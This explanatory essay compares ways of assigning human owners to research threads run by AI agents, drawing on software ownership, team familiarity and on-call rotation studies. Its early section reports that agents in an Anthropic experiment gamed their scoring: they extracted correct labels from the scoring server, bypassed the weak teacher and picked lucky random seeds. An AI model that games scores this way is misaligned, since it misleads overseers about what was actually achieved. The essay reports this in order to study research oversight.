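# Rotating human ownership of AI-driven research threads

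## What it means to own a research thread that AI agents run

AI companies now hand long stretches of their research to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, such as writing code and running experiments. A human researcher, the owner, still chooses what the agents work on and answers for the results. A laboratory can keep one owner throughout, replace the owner on a planned schedule, or share the role among several people. Comparing these arrangements requires some idea of what an owner does, and a study published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents one case closely.

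### Nine agents and one problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

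The measure of success was a single number, the "performance gap recovered" or PGR. It is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when the student does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

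Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained models, analysed the results and posted its findings to a forum the other agents could read. It could submit predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as it liked. The agents chose the order of these steps themselves. In earlier runs the researchers had tried a fixed workflow (propose, plan, code, test, train, analyse), and the results got worse because the agents could no longer stop to run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

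People made most of their decisions before and after the run. Beforehand, they picked the problem, the score, the two models and the data. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these different directions, the nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended at a little under three times the human score, well short of 0.97.

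After the run, people had to work out how much of the result to believe, because some agents had found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of math tasks, one agent bypassed the weak teacher and relied on the most common answer usually being correct. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and checking which version scored higher. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and new ones appeared when they patched the environment. People caught the offending entries and disqualified them.

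They also tested the surviving methods on other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the team tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. An owner who had stopped at 0.97 would have greatly overstated what the agents had discovered.

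### The vocabulary of ownership

All of this belongs to a single research thread, meaning one continuing line of investigation with its question, experiments, code, results and open decisions. The thread includes the five-day run, the development runs before it and the production test after it, and some of its work is unfinished. For example, Wen and colleagues suspect that the production test failed because their method of eliciting the large model's preferences was too crude, but they did not try richer methods, and somebody has to decide whether to do so.

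The owner is the named researcher who decides the thread's direction and answers for its results. For example, Anthropic could have made one of the five people who signed its study the owner and another the deputy, a named person who follows the thread and can take over from the owner. The owner's term is how long they hold the thread before another person takes over. Rotation means replacing the owner on a planned schedule. Replacing an owner who resigns, falls ill or moves to a more urgent project is not rotation, because nobody planned the date.

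Handover is the transfer of the thread, with its knowledge and duties, from one owner to the next. If the first owner's term had ended on the evening the agents reached 0.97, before the tests on new data and the disappointing production trial, the successor would have received the agents' forum posts, their code, a very good score and perhaps a warning that some entries looked suspicious. Whether the successor ordered those tests at once, or trusted the score and built on it, would have depended a great deal on what the first owner passed on.

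AI-run research has an advantage here because the agents' logs record every failed idea and dead end by default, while human researchers tend to publish their successes and forget the rest. The study kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. A successor can search these logs but may not be able to absorb them in a reasonable time, and they may not contain the previous owner's reasons for trusting one result and doubting another.

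### Deciding, knowing and answering

The word "owner" covers the right to decide, knowledge of the work and the duty to answer for it. In a small project without agents, one person tends to have all three, since whoever ran the experiments knows them. Agents make it much easier to have the right to decide and the duty to answer without the knowledge.

Owning a research thread includes the right to make decisions about it. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of an AI system whose developers relied heavily on agents, provides a rare count of who decided what. Humans made the final choice in 93.4% of the decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of those about methods and parameters. But the agents came to do more between instructions. Over four weeks, the daily median number of actions they took per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. This is one project, and the percentages depend on what counts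 as a decision. They may leave out small choices that an agent makes on its way to a result.

Knowledge of the work is harder to keep. One method in the Anthropic study, with a PGR of 0.75, is called Overlap Density. It scores each training example by how well the weak teacher's label fits the strong model's own internal grouping of similar examples, then trains on the better half. An owner can follow that explanation in a minute, but needs far longer to learn whether the code does this, which variants failed, and whether the gain comes from the idea or from a lucky random seed. Picking lucky seeds was another of the agents' tricks. An owner working eight hours a day has 40 hours in five days to follow 800 agent-hours, so each hour of the owner's attention would have to cover 20 hours of agent work.

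Wen and colleagues are not very worried about this yet. They could understand the agents' ideas, and understanding and checking them took much less time than coming up with them would have. They expect ideas to become harder to verify if laboratories reward agents for results alone. How well owners understand agents' work in practice is an empirical question, and an owner can approve a method without being able to explain it.

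The owner of a thread also has a duty to answer for its results. If the 0.97 had turned out to rest on extracted labels, someone would have had to say so, withdraw the claim and explain how it got through. An agent cannot fulfil that duty in any useful sense, though people readily talk as if it could. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed documents produced by AI. Managers who were told that the work came from an AI team member called Alex-3 monitored it 16% less intensively than those who were told it came from an unnamed AI tool, and they shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI. One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong at their organisation, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. The study concerned office documents, but a research group that speaks of "the agents' result" could start to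 shift accountability in the same way. Naming an owner is meant to prevent this, but whether accountability rules succeed is a separate question.

Naming an owner guarantees little by itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds that developers often offer a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. In such cases, the survey warns, unchecked results are most likely to start passing as checked when an agent hands its output to a human. An owner who has full authority and is formally accountable, but knows little about the work, would create exactly this risk.

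When a research thread changes owners, some parts of ownership transfer faster than others. A laboratory can transfer the right to decide and the duty to answer for the thread with one email, but the new owner has to rebuild the knowledge. In the meantime, the old owner still has that knowledge but no longer has the authority to act on it.

### How much work the agents do

The Anthropic study was an experiment on a problem that suited automation unusually well, as Anthropic itself stresses, because a server could score every attempt. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published figures on everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on September 6, put agent use across its research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June the total had still been below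 that of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.)

In the preceding six months, over half of the tasks that the agents finished successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI stated that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy, which are an owner's decisions.

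OpenAI's second report on research acceleration, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave newer estimates on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Median daily use had reached $2,400 per researcher.

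OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so part of the rise could come from better delegation. The September and November figures also measure different things: "over half" is a share of the successful longer tasks, while 35% is a share of all the longer tasks, and OpenAI updated its method in between. Either way, a research thread contains so many tasks of this size that its owner will have to step in repeatedly, and will need to know enough about the thread each time to do so well.

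Agent runtime is the easiest of these numbers to misread. The 3.1 agent-workdays mean that about 24.8 hours of agent activity, much of it in parallel, accompany each eight-hour human day. Time spent on a wrong idea counts as much as time spent on a right one, so the ratio does not measure research output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* in Fortune, opened by treating it as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the runtime yields 3.1 times the science.

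The number of experiments is a somewhat better guide, and it has not kept pace with use of the agents. Experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, but computing power had grown as well. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment on the November charts, noted that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out while use of the agents had risen by roughly 900% since July. A shortage of computing power might explain some of that, so the extra agent work wasn't necessarily wasted. Runtime also doesn't show how much of the agents' work a person read, checked or understood, which matters most for ownership. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their average daily peak, and in interviews they still complained about the agents' research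 judgment and about "AI slop".

### Stay, change or share

A laboratory can keep the same owner on a research thread that AI agents run, change the owner on a schedule, or have the owner share the duty. If the owner stays, the laboratory relies on one researcher to build up knowledge of the thread and answer for it from the first question to the last result. Under rotation, each owner serves a fixed term, then a successor takes over and examines work that somebody else approved. If the duty is shared, the thread has a deputy or a second reader as well as an owner, and the laboratory may rotate that second person while the owner stays.

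Much of the disagreement is about the kind of error seen in the Anthropic study. A newcomer with no stake in the 0.97 figure might have asked sooner where it came from, but would have known less about the scoring server and the earlier patches, and might have missed the trick that a long-term owner had learned to look for.

As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have compared these arrangements in AI-run research, or even tested rotating human owners there. The evidence has to come from other settings where people take over one another's work: software teams with turnover, engineers who take turns on call, banks that reassign loan officers, audit firms that change the partner in charge, hospitals where doctors hand over patients, and research groups that gain and lose members. None of these is a close match. In most of them, the person who leaves did much of the work and takes the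 memory of it along, whereas in an AI-run thread the agents did most of the work and their logs and code remain. A new owner may therefore lose less at handover than a new loan officer does, or may inherit a vast record that the previous owner never fully understood either.

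## The case for one owner throughout

An owner who has followed a research thread from the start remembers the reasons for earlier decisions. Suppose the agents stopped using a dataset in the second week. The log will record that they stopped, and perhaps that the scores were poor, but the owner may remember that half of the labels were wrong, so the poor scores were no evidence against the method. A successor who had only the log could discard a good method or bring the bad dataset back.

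Staying also helps an owner notice slow drift. A thread might, for example, measure what share of 1,000 difficult questions a model answers honestly. In week three the agents drop 150 questions that take too long to run. In week five they switch to a cheaper automatic grader, and in week eight they start counting a refusal as an honest answer. Each change is easy to defend, but together they could lift the score from 60% to 75% without making the model any more honest. Someone who took over in week six would probably accept the shorter test and the cheaper grader as given. The original owner knows what the thread was meant to measure, though an owner who approved every step may have got used to the changes.

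Finally, a permanent owner can't leave a problem for a successor. If a result looks suspicious in the last week of a fixed term, the owner can leave the awkward check to the next owner, who can later say that the error was already there. A permanent owner who skips the check will probably have to deal with the consequences, provided they still have the job when the error is found.

### The directly responsible individual

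Technology companies often name one "directly responsible individual" (DRI) for a project. Willison (2026), in *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, traces the term to Apple and uses a definition from the software company GitLab's handbook, in which the DRI is the person "ultimately accountable for the success or failure" of a particular piece of work.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that an agent should never be the directly responsible individual (DRI) for a project, because only humans can take accountability for their actions. He cites a 1979 IBM training slide, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable.

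The slide's conclusion is stricter than an argument about DRIs requires. A laboratory can let agents make some decisions and still require a person to answer for the outcome. An agent can write an apology or a thorough report on its mistake, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and the laboratory may have replaced it with a newer model by the time anyone finds the error.

This is a good reason to have a human owner, but not to keep the same one throughout. A laboratory could name a new DRI every three months and always have exactly one. The case for continuity also depends on people doing the job better the longer they have had the thread. The largest body of data on anything close to this comes from software engineering.

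### How to measure code ownership

Software teams keep their code in systems that record every change, or "commit", along with the name of the person who made it. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, in *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, used these records in 2011 to measure how far each part of a program had an owner. They calculated each developer's share of the work on a component:

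developer's share = developer's commits to the component ÷ all commits to the component

A component's "ownership" is the highest share that any one developer has. Developers with a share of at least 5% are major contributors, and the rest are minor contributors.

For example, suppose a component has 200 commits, of which Ana made 120, Ben 50, Carla 18, Dan 8 and Eve 4. Ana's share is 60%, so the component's ownership is 0.60. Dan and Eve each made fewer than 10 commits, which is 5% of the total, so they are minor contributors and the other three are major ones. Suppose another component also has 200 commits, but one developer made 50, two made 30 each and fifteen made 6 each. Its ownership is 0.25 and it has fifteen minor contributors.

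Bird and colleagues expected components with many occasional contributors to fail more often. Developers who rarely work on a component tend to know less about it and so make more mistakes, and many small contributions are hard to check. When a component has a strong owner, everyone else also has one person to ask.

### Windows Vista and Windows 7

They tested this on Windows Vista and Windows 7, which more than 2,000 developers worked on. The components were thousands of finished program files, such as drivers and shared libraries. For each one, they counted the failures Microsoft recorded before release and in the first six months afterwards, ignoring any that the development team didn't think important enough to fix.

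Bacchelli's university lecture *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, which reproduces the main results, compares two of these files. A.dll had 8 contributors, 4 of them minor, and its top contributor made 49% of the commits. B.dll had 78 contributors, 74 of them minor, and its top contributor made 22%. B.dll had eight times as many failures before release and twice as many afterwards. But B.dll was also larger, and developers had changed far more of it during the project, and large, heavily changed files tend to fail more often anyway.

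Across all the files, the number of minor contributors correlated strongly with the number of failures. For failures before release, the Spearman correlation was 0.86 in Vista and 0.93 in Windows 7. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The top contributor's share correlated more weakly with failures, at −0.49 for Vista both before and after release and −0.29 for Windows 7 before release. The correlation for Windows 7 after release was close to zero, but this is hard to interpret because many Windows 7 files had no recorded failures yet when the team did its analysis.

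Bird and colleagues dealt with cases like B.dll by using regression, which estimates how much one factor adds to a model that already contains others. They started with size, complexity and churn (how much of the code had changed), then added the ownership measures in turn. The table gives the percentage of the variation in failures that each model explained.

| Factors in the model | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
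|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, complexity and churn | 26% | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| The same, plus number of minor contributors | 46% | 41% | 70% | 21% |
| The same, plus number of major contributors | 48% | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| The same, plus top contributor's share | 50% | 44% | 72% | 22% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the number of minor contributors. The top contributor's share adds at most two percentage points, though it might have added more if it had been entered earlier, because it overlaps with the other measures.

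This makes the study weaker evidence against rotation than it may seem. If four owners take charge of a component in turn and each makes 50 of its 200 commits, its ownership is 0.25, as in the crowded example above, but it has no minor contributors. The Windows results give reason to worry about many people making small changes to a component they barely know. They give much less reason to worry about four people who each own it properly for a while. They also do not measure how long anyone stayed.

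### Weaker results elsewhere

The same five researchers had earlier compared Vista with two open-source programs, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox, in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010). They found a link between ownership and failures in all three, but its strength varied.

In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc hoped to establish a general "ownership law" but ended up arguing that none exists. They studied seven open-source Java projects in four set-ups, analysing either single files or packages (groups of related files) and counting commits either since the previous release or over the project's whole history. In the best set-up, fewer than half of the projects had a correlation above 0.5 between an ownership measure and faults, and in the worst, none did.

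The size of a file or package was usually a better guide to its faults than its ownership was. In packages of the Eclipse project JDT, the correlation between the number of minor contributors and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when Foucault and colleagues controlled for size. In another project, Camel, it fell from 0.30 to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. The choice of period also mattered. In the Eclipse project Equinox, packages with a more dominant top contributor had more faults if one counted only commits since the last release, but fewer over the whole history.

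The 5% threshold may be part of the trouble. A source file often has only a handful of commits, and one commit out of ten already gives a developer a 10% share. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, therefore raised the threshold to 50% when they studied individual files and directories in four Microsoft products (Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows).

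With this change the link reappeared. Files with a more dominant top contributor needed fewer bug fixes in all six releases that Greiler and colleagues examined, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.48. For directories, the correlations with average file ownership were stronger, between −0.46 and −0.68. Files in which nobody had made at least half of the changes had about six times as many bugs as the rest. A model that used only ownership measures found a median of 60% of the directories with bugs, and about three quarters of those it flagged contained one. A lack of ownership therefore cannot account for all the defects, as they point out.

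Greiler and colleagues also interviewed six engineers from the Office team, which discourages strong individual ownership and has an expert approve changes instead. Some files lacked a main contributor because they were being handed over from one person or team to another. Other files had several teams working on them because of how the software's architecture divided the work. The engineers were comfortable with weak ownership they knew about and had chosen, but were concerned when it surprised them. The researchers advise against simply imposing strong ownership, partly because it stops knowledge from spreading.

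### Difficult code may attract many hands

These studies all compared existing code. None assigned some components to one developer and others to many, so another factor could have affected both the number of contributors and the number of failures.

Difficulty is the obvious factor that could both attract minor contributors to a component and make it fail. Bird and colleagues give the example of a developer who has to change a playback library that somebody else owns to fix media playback in Internet Explorer. If many programs depend on that library, it will collect many minor contributors, and it may also fail more often because it has to work in so many situations. Barring the minor contributors would not make the library simpler, and might leave some necessary fixes undone. Size, complexity and churn reflect some of this difficulty, but probably not all of it.

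Bugs can also bring in contributors who come to fix them. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out when they calculated who owned a file, and got very similar results when they included them. That makes this explanation less likely, but developers may still make other kinds of changes to troublesome code.

In the more recent *Code Ownership* (2024), Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn examined 25 releases of seven open-source systems. They trained models on one release to predict which files in the next would have defects, using ownership and dozens of other measures of the code and its history. Commit-based ownership was the most important predictor. In the median release, it carried the most weight in 97% of the correct predictions of a defective file. This result is much stronger than that of Foucault and colleagues, even though both studies include Camel and the search library Lucene.

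From this, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn suggest that teams could reduce the risk of defects by keeping ownership above 0.5. They are reversing the model's rule that files with ownership below 0.5 are more likely to have defects. Files at or above 0.5 may well be less likely to have them, but that doesn't mean a file will improve when a manager gives it a stronger owner. Patients who see many specialists are sicker than average, and sending them all to a single doctor would not make them well. The study did not test whether raising ownership reduces defects.

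A more basic problem is that agents make most of the commits in AI-run research, so by these measures they would own almost everything and the human owner almost nothing. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) had already objected in *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* that such measures count only who wrote the changes, although developers also contribute a great deal by reviewing them. The owner of an AI-run thread mostly reviews work and makes decisions.

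The numbers therefore do not apply to research threads, but the explanation for them might. If people make more mistakes in work they know only slightly, a new owner is most likely to make them in the first weeks of a term. A new owner can also do more damage than an occasional contributor to Windows, who could harm only one component, because the owner can redirect the whole thread.

### Familiarity with the team

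Continuity also lets people get to know one another's work. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied this at an Indian software services company in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*. They defined a team's familiarity as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together. A team of four has six pairs, so its familiarity is 1 if three pairs have worked together twice and the other three never have.

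In *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, Huckman and Staats (2013) studied 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees at Wipro, measuring familiarity over the previous three years. When familiarity was 50% higher, teams produced 19% fewer defects and strayed 30% less from their budgets. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or the project manager.

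This suggests that a laboratory cannot make up for a change of owner just by choosing somebody senior. In the 2009 study, performance was consistently linked to years in a particular role but not to years at the firm, so a successor who has owned other threads may start with an advantage.

Huckman and Staats collect similar evidence from other fields. In a NASA study, tired flight crews who had flown together made about half as many errors as rested crews who had not. But they acknowledge that most of this work concerns fairly routine tasks such as flying, surgery and auditing. In more innovative work, new people may bring ideas that are worth more than familiarity, and in some settings teams get worse when they stay together too long. Research is closer to innovative work than to flying a plane, although many of an owner's checks are routine.

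Most of an owner's "team" in AI-run research are agents. The owner can learn their habits, such as which shortcuts they take and when their summaries are too optimistic. Some of that knowledge will go out of date when the laboratory switches to a new model, even if the owner stays. A successor who has used the same model on another thread may already know its habits. Only familiarity with this thread is unique to the previous owner, and the Wipro data do not measure it.

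Owning a thread for a long time doesn't guarantee close contact with the work either. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a study of three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, found that working together in the same place improved later performance significantly more than working together from different places. An owner who has read only the agents' weekly summaries for a year may know the thread less well than one who spent two months reading their code.

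### Holding AI agents to a direction

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a system that builds continuity into research by AI agents themselves. Six agents, running on models from three companies, choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 "ticks", and in each tick every agent receives an update and responds once.

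Station's agents work on questions that have no score to measure their progress. Du and Chung worried that, without one, agents would drop a hard question after a few failures, move to an easier one and persuade themselves that it was important. They call this the streetlight effect, searching where the light is good instead of where the answer is likely to be.

Their remedy is to make one agent the Supervisor. Every other agent must send it a research proposal and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on the agents regularly and refuses nearly all requests to change course early. The lack of an essential software package can justify a change, but negative results and bugs cannot. The Supervisor may not suggest directions of its own. Every 50 ticks, the agents also go through "Meta Reflection", in which GPT-5.5 plays an outside expert and criticises their recent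 work.

Du and Chung tested Station by giving it the questions behind three published machine-learning papers, withholding the answers and counting how many of the findings it rediscovered. It rediscovered 62.7% on average, compared with between 14.4% and 20.6% for two other research systems.

They did not test the 60-tick rule by itself. On one of the three tasks, they removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together and ran Station three more times. The share of findings it recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average time an agent spent on a project fell from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. The biggest losses were in findings that required agents to build on their earlier results, as one would expect if persistence helps. But losing the outside criticism could have caused some or all of the drop. Even without either mechanism, Station's 57.9% was far above the 19.2% recovered by the best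 of the other systems on this task, so most of its lead came from something else.

Persistence also helps only if the agent has chosen a good direction. Du and Chung asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. Three quarters of them scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. The Supervisor is told to approve most first proposals with little scrutiny, so the rule can keep an agent on a poor idea for 60 ticks.

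Some of this reasoning applies to human owners. A new owner who did not choose the question and does not know why the last three attempts failed may quickly replace that question with an easier one. But Station's rule protects the direction of the research without requiring the same agent to pursue it for the whole run. Ordinary agents leave after 150 ticks at most, and a successor can inherit their name and private notes. Only the Supervisor normally stays on, for continuity. A laboratory could likewise rotate its owners and require each new one to keep the existing direction for the first few weeks, unless they found a serious error.

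The minimum commitment rule also corrects a tendency of Station's agents to give up too early, which human owners may not share. A researcher who has spent a year on a thread and told colleagues it will work may be more likely to give up too late, and the rule does nothing to prevent that.

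## The case for changing the owner on a schedule

The basic argument for rotation is that handovers go better on planned dates, while the previous owner still works at the laboratory and can explain the thread. Every owner eventually leaves, so a laboratory that never plans handovers will still have them, and they may come after the person who knows the thread best has gone.

An owner who expects to stay has little reason to record why the agents dropped a dataset. A fixed handover date provides one, because the owner will have to explain the decision to a successor, whose questions will show where the explanation falls short. After a few handovers, the thread should have notes that a newcomer can use.

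Rotation also makes a thread less dependent on one person. Software engineers talk about a project's "bus factor", the smallest number of people whose departure would leave it without enough knowledge to continue. If only the owner understands a thread, its bus factor is 1. A former owner elsewhere in the laboratory raises it to 2, at least until they forget the details.

Fatigue is another reason to rotate owners. Agents run overnight and at weekends, and an owner may check their output less carefully in the twelfth month than in the first. A new owner might also see errors that the last one missed, which is one reason regulators set fixed terms for auditors. Engineers who run large online services have long taken turns on call to limit fatigue and dependence on individuals.

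### How an on-call rota works

*Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large computer systems, describes how the company's site reliability engineers look after services such as Search and Gmail. An engineer on call has to be reachable outside working hours and able to start work on a failure quickly, typically within five minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service with a target of 99.99% availability can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so a single outage that waits half an hour for a response misses the target.

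The sequel, Google's *On-Call*, describes what the engineer does during a shift. Suppose Ana is the primary responder for a payments service this week and Ben is the secondary. Ana starts by reading the handoff note from the previous shift, which mentions a server that keeps restarting. At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, payments begin to fail and an alert goes to her phone. If she doesn't answer, it goes to Ben. She looks up the alert in the team's playbook, a set of short guides with likely causes and things to try. She first limits the harm to users, for instance by undoing the latest software release, and then looks for the cause. If she can't find it, she escalates by calling in the developers who wrote the software. At the end of the week, she sends a handoff note to the next engineer.

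After a serious incident, the team writes a "postmortem" with a full timeline and a list of changes that would stop it happening again. Google asks its engineers to describe events without blaming individuals, so that people have no reason to hide their mistakes.

In the Google podcast episode *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, an engineer with nearly 15 years in the job, recommends a primary and a secondary responder over two equal primaries. With two people in charge, colleagues don't know whom to ask, and each of the two may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. A secondary also stays fresh and can take on a second, unrelated failure. During the shift, the primary has "temporary equivalent authority to a vice president" over the product's reliability, even if somebody else knows the system better. So on-call engineers rotate, but there is always one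 directly responsible individual.

Like an owner who leaves an awkward check to the next owner, an on-call engineer can dismiss an alert as a passing glitch, and it will probably wake the next person on the rota instead. Google recommends filing a bug report for every alert, linking repeat alerts to the same report, and having teammates follow up when a handoff note is poor. A laboratory that rotates owners could do the same with suspicious results, so that an open question stays linked to the person who first saw it.

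### Why Google wants eight engineers

Google works out the size of the team from a limit on each person's load. Reliability engineers should spend at least half of their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter of it on call. Two people are on call at any time, so the smallest possible team is:

engineers needed = people on duty ÷ largest share of time each may serve = 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8

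If eight people take week-long shifts in pairs, each person is on duty one week in four, or 13 weeks a year. A team split between two sites in different time zones needs about six engineers at each site, and nobody has to work at night.

Google also limits engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift, because it found that an incident takes six hours on average, including the search for the cause, the repair, the postmortem and the follow-up fixes. With more than two, engineers tend to patch the immediate problem and skip the rest. Tired and stressed people also jump to conclusions. If an outside system caused the first three alerts of the week, they may be tempted to blame it for the fourth without checking.

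The figure of eight people depends on Google's 25% limit, which is a policy rather than a finding. A team that accepted one week in three would need six. Google does not compare teams that follow the limit with teams that don't.

A rota can also have too many people. Engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. Google wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter, and has its engineers practise on simulated failures in an exercise called the "Wheel of Misfortune".

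### Moving a service to a new team

Weekly shifts pass between people who already know the service, so a better comparison for a change of owner is a case in Google's second chapter. A team in Kirkland, Washington, handed responsibility for three services to a new team in Mountain View, California. Of the new team's seven members, two were experienced reliability engineers, one came from product development and four had just joined the company. They had three months to prepare, while most Google teams expect a new recruit to need three to nine months.

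The two experienced engineers drew up a checklist of about two dozen skills, such as reversing a bad release or moving traffic away from a group of machines. The team read the old team's daily handoff notes and postmortems, and acted out recent incidents. After two months, three of the seven began shadowing the Kirkland engineers on their shifts. After three months, they took over as primary responders with Kirkland as backup, and the new recruits joined the rota later.

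The preparation proved useful sooner than anyone expected. The London team that shared the work moved to another project, and a new team in Zürich used the Mountain View team's training materials to learn the same services. The Mountain View engineers expected more people to come and go, so they then turned their checklist into exercises that a single newcomer could do with little help.

This example illustrates the case for rotation on a small scale, because one handover produced the materials for the next. However, it is Google's own account of a success, and it includes no comparison with a similar team that lacked the materials. The incoming engineers were also learning to keep existing services running and weren't asked to decide what the services should be for.

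### What on-call rotates and what it leaves alone

When Ana's week ends, the same eight engineers still look after the payments service, with the same availability target, and she will be on duty again about three weeks later. Her vice president's authority let her do what was necessary to get payments working, but not turn the service into something else. If a service fails too often, Google's reliability engineers can give the duty back to its developers for a while.

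An on-call rotation passes the duty to respond around a group that continues to own the service. Rotating the owner of a research thread also transfers the right to set its direction. The new owner can drop the hypothesis, choose a different measure of success, or declare a result sound enough to build on.

The two jobs also differ in how people know they have succeeded. A responder who has never seen a particular failure can still tell when it is over, because payments go through again. A research thread often has no such signal. In Anthropic's experiment, the 0.97 looked like success until people ran further tests.

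Some parts of a thread are nevertheless very like on-call work:

| What happens | What someone has to decide | Could a person on duty for a week decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine fails and a training run stops | Which machine to replace and where to restart | Yes |
| Agents use up their computing budget overnight | Whether to pause them | Yes, if the owner has set a limit |
| A model's error suddenly rises during training | Whether to restart, and with what settings | Partly, because new settings change the experiment |
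| A score jumps from 0.40 to 0.97 | Whether the method works or the agents found a trick | They could pause the run, but judging the result takes knowledge of the thread |
| Three experiments in a row find nothing | Whether to give up the hypothesis | No |
| The agents propose four follow-up studies | Which to pursue | No |

The fatigue argument mostly concerns the first three rows. A laboratory can relieve much of that fatigue with a rota for failed runs and alerts across all its threads, without changing any owners. The other two arguments, about notes and dependence on one person, apply to every row, so they are better reasons to rotate owners as well.

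### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

Research laboratories were using on-call engineers before agents could do much of the work. In late 2021, a team at Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta announced that it would publish its notes, including a day-by-day logbook, partly to show how much human effort such a run takes. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, the 114-page logbook documents the work of the on-call engineers who kept the training going between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022.

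The people on duty came from the team building the model. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that use the logbook as their main example, describes them spending much of the day watching graphs of the model's progress and the state of the machines. They replaced broken machines, paused unstable runs and restarted them from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, so failures had to be dealt with even at night.

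Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, more than one every two days, and they estimate over 70 automatic restarts. They took more than 100 machines out of service. In a Hacker News discussion started by nharada, one reader quotes a logbook entry about the cloud provider accidentally deleting the team's entire cluster. *OPT-175B* estimates that the team spent only 52% to 59% of the period training. That estimate may be too low, because it assumes the chips always ran at the highest speed Meta reported. But even at 59% of a 56-day run, the team lost about 23 days, or roughly $1.4 million at $2,500 an hour.

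Replacing a machine is ordinary on-call work, but some of the problems needed scientific judgement. Several times the model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors, shot up when it should have been falling. Zhang and colleagues found that they could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They also learned to choose the checkpoint using two internal measurements that tended to go wrong at the same time as the loss. The next person on duty can follow a rule like that from a playbook without having worked it out.

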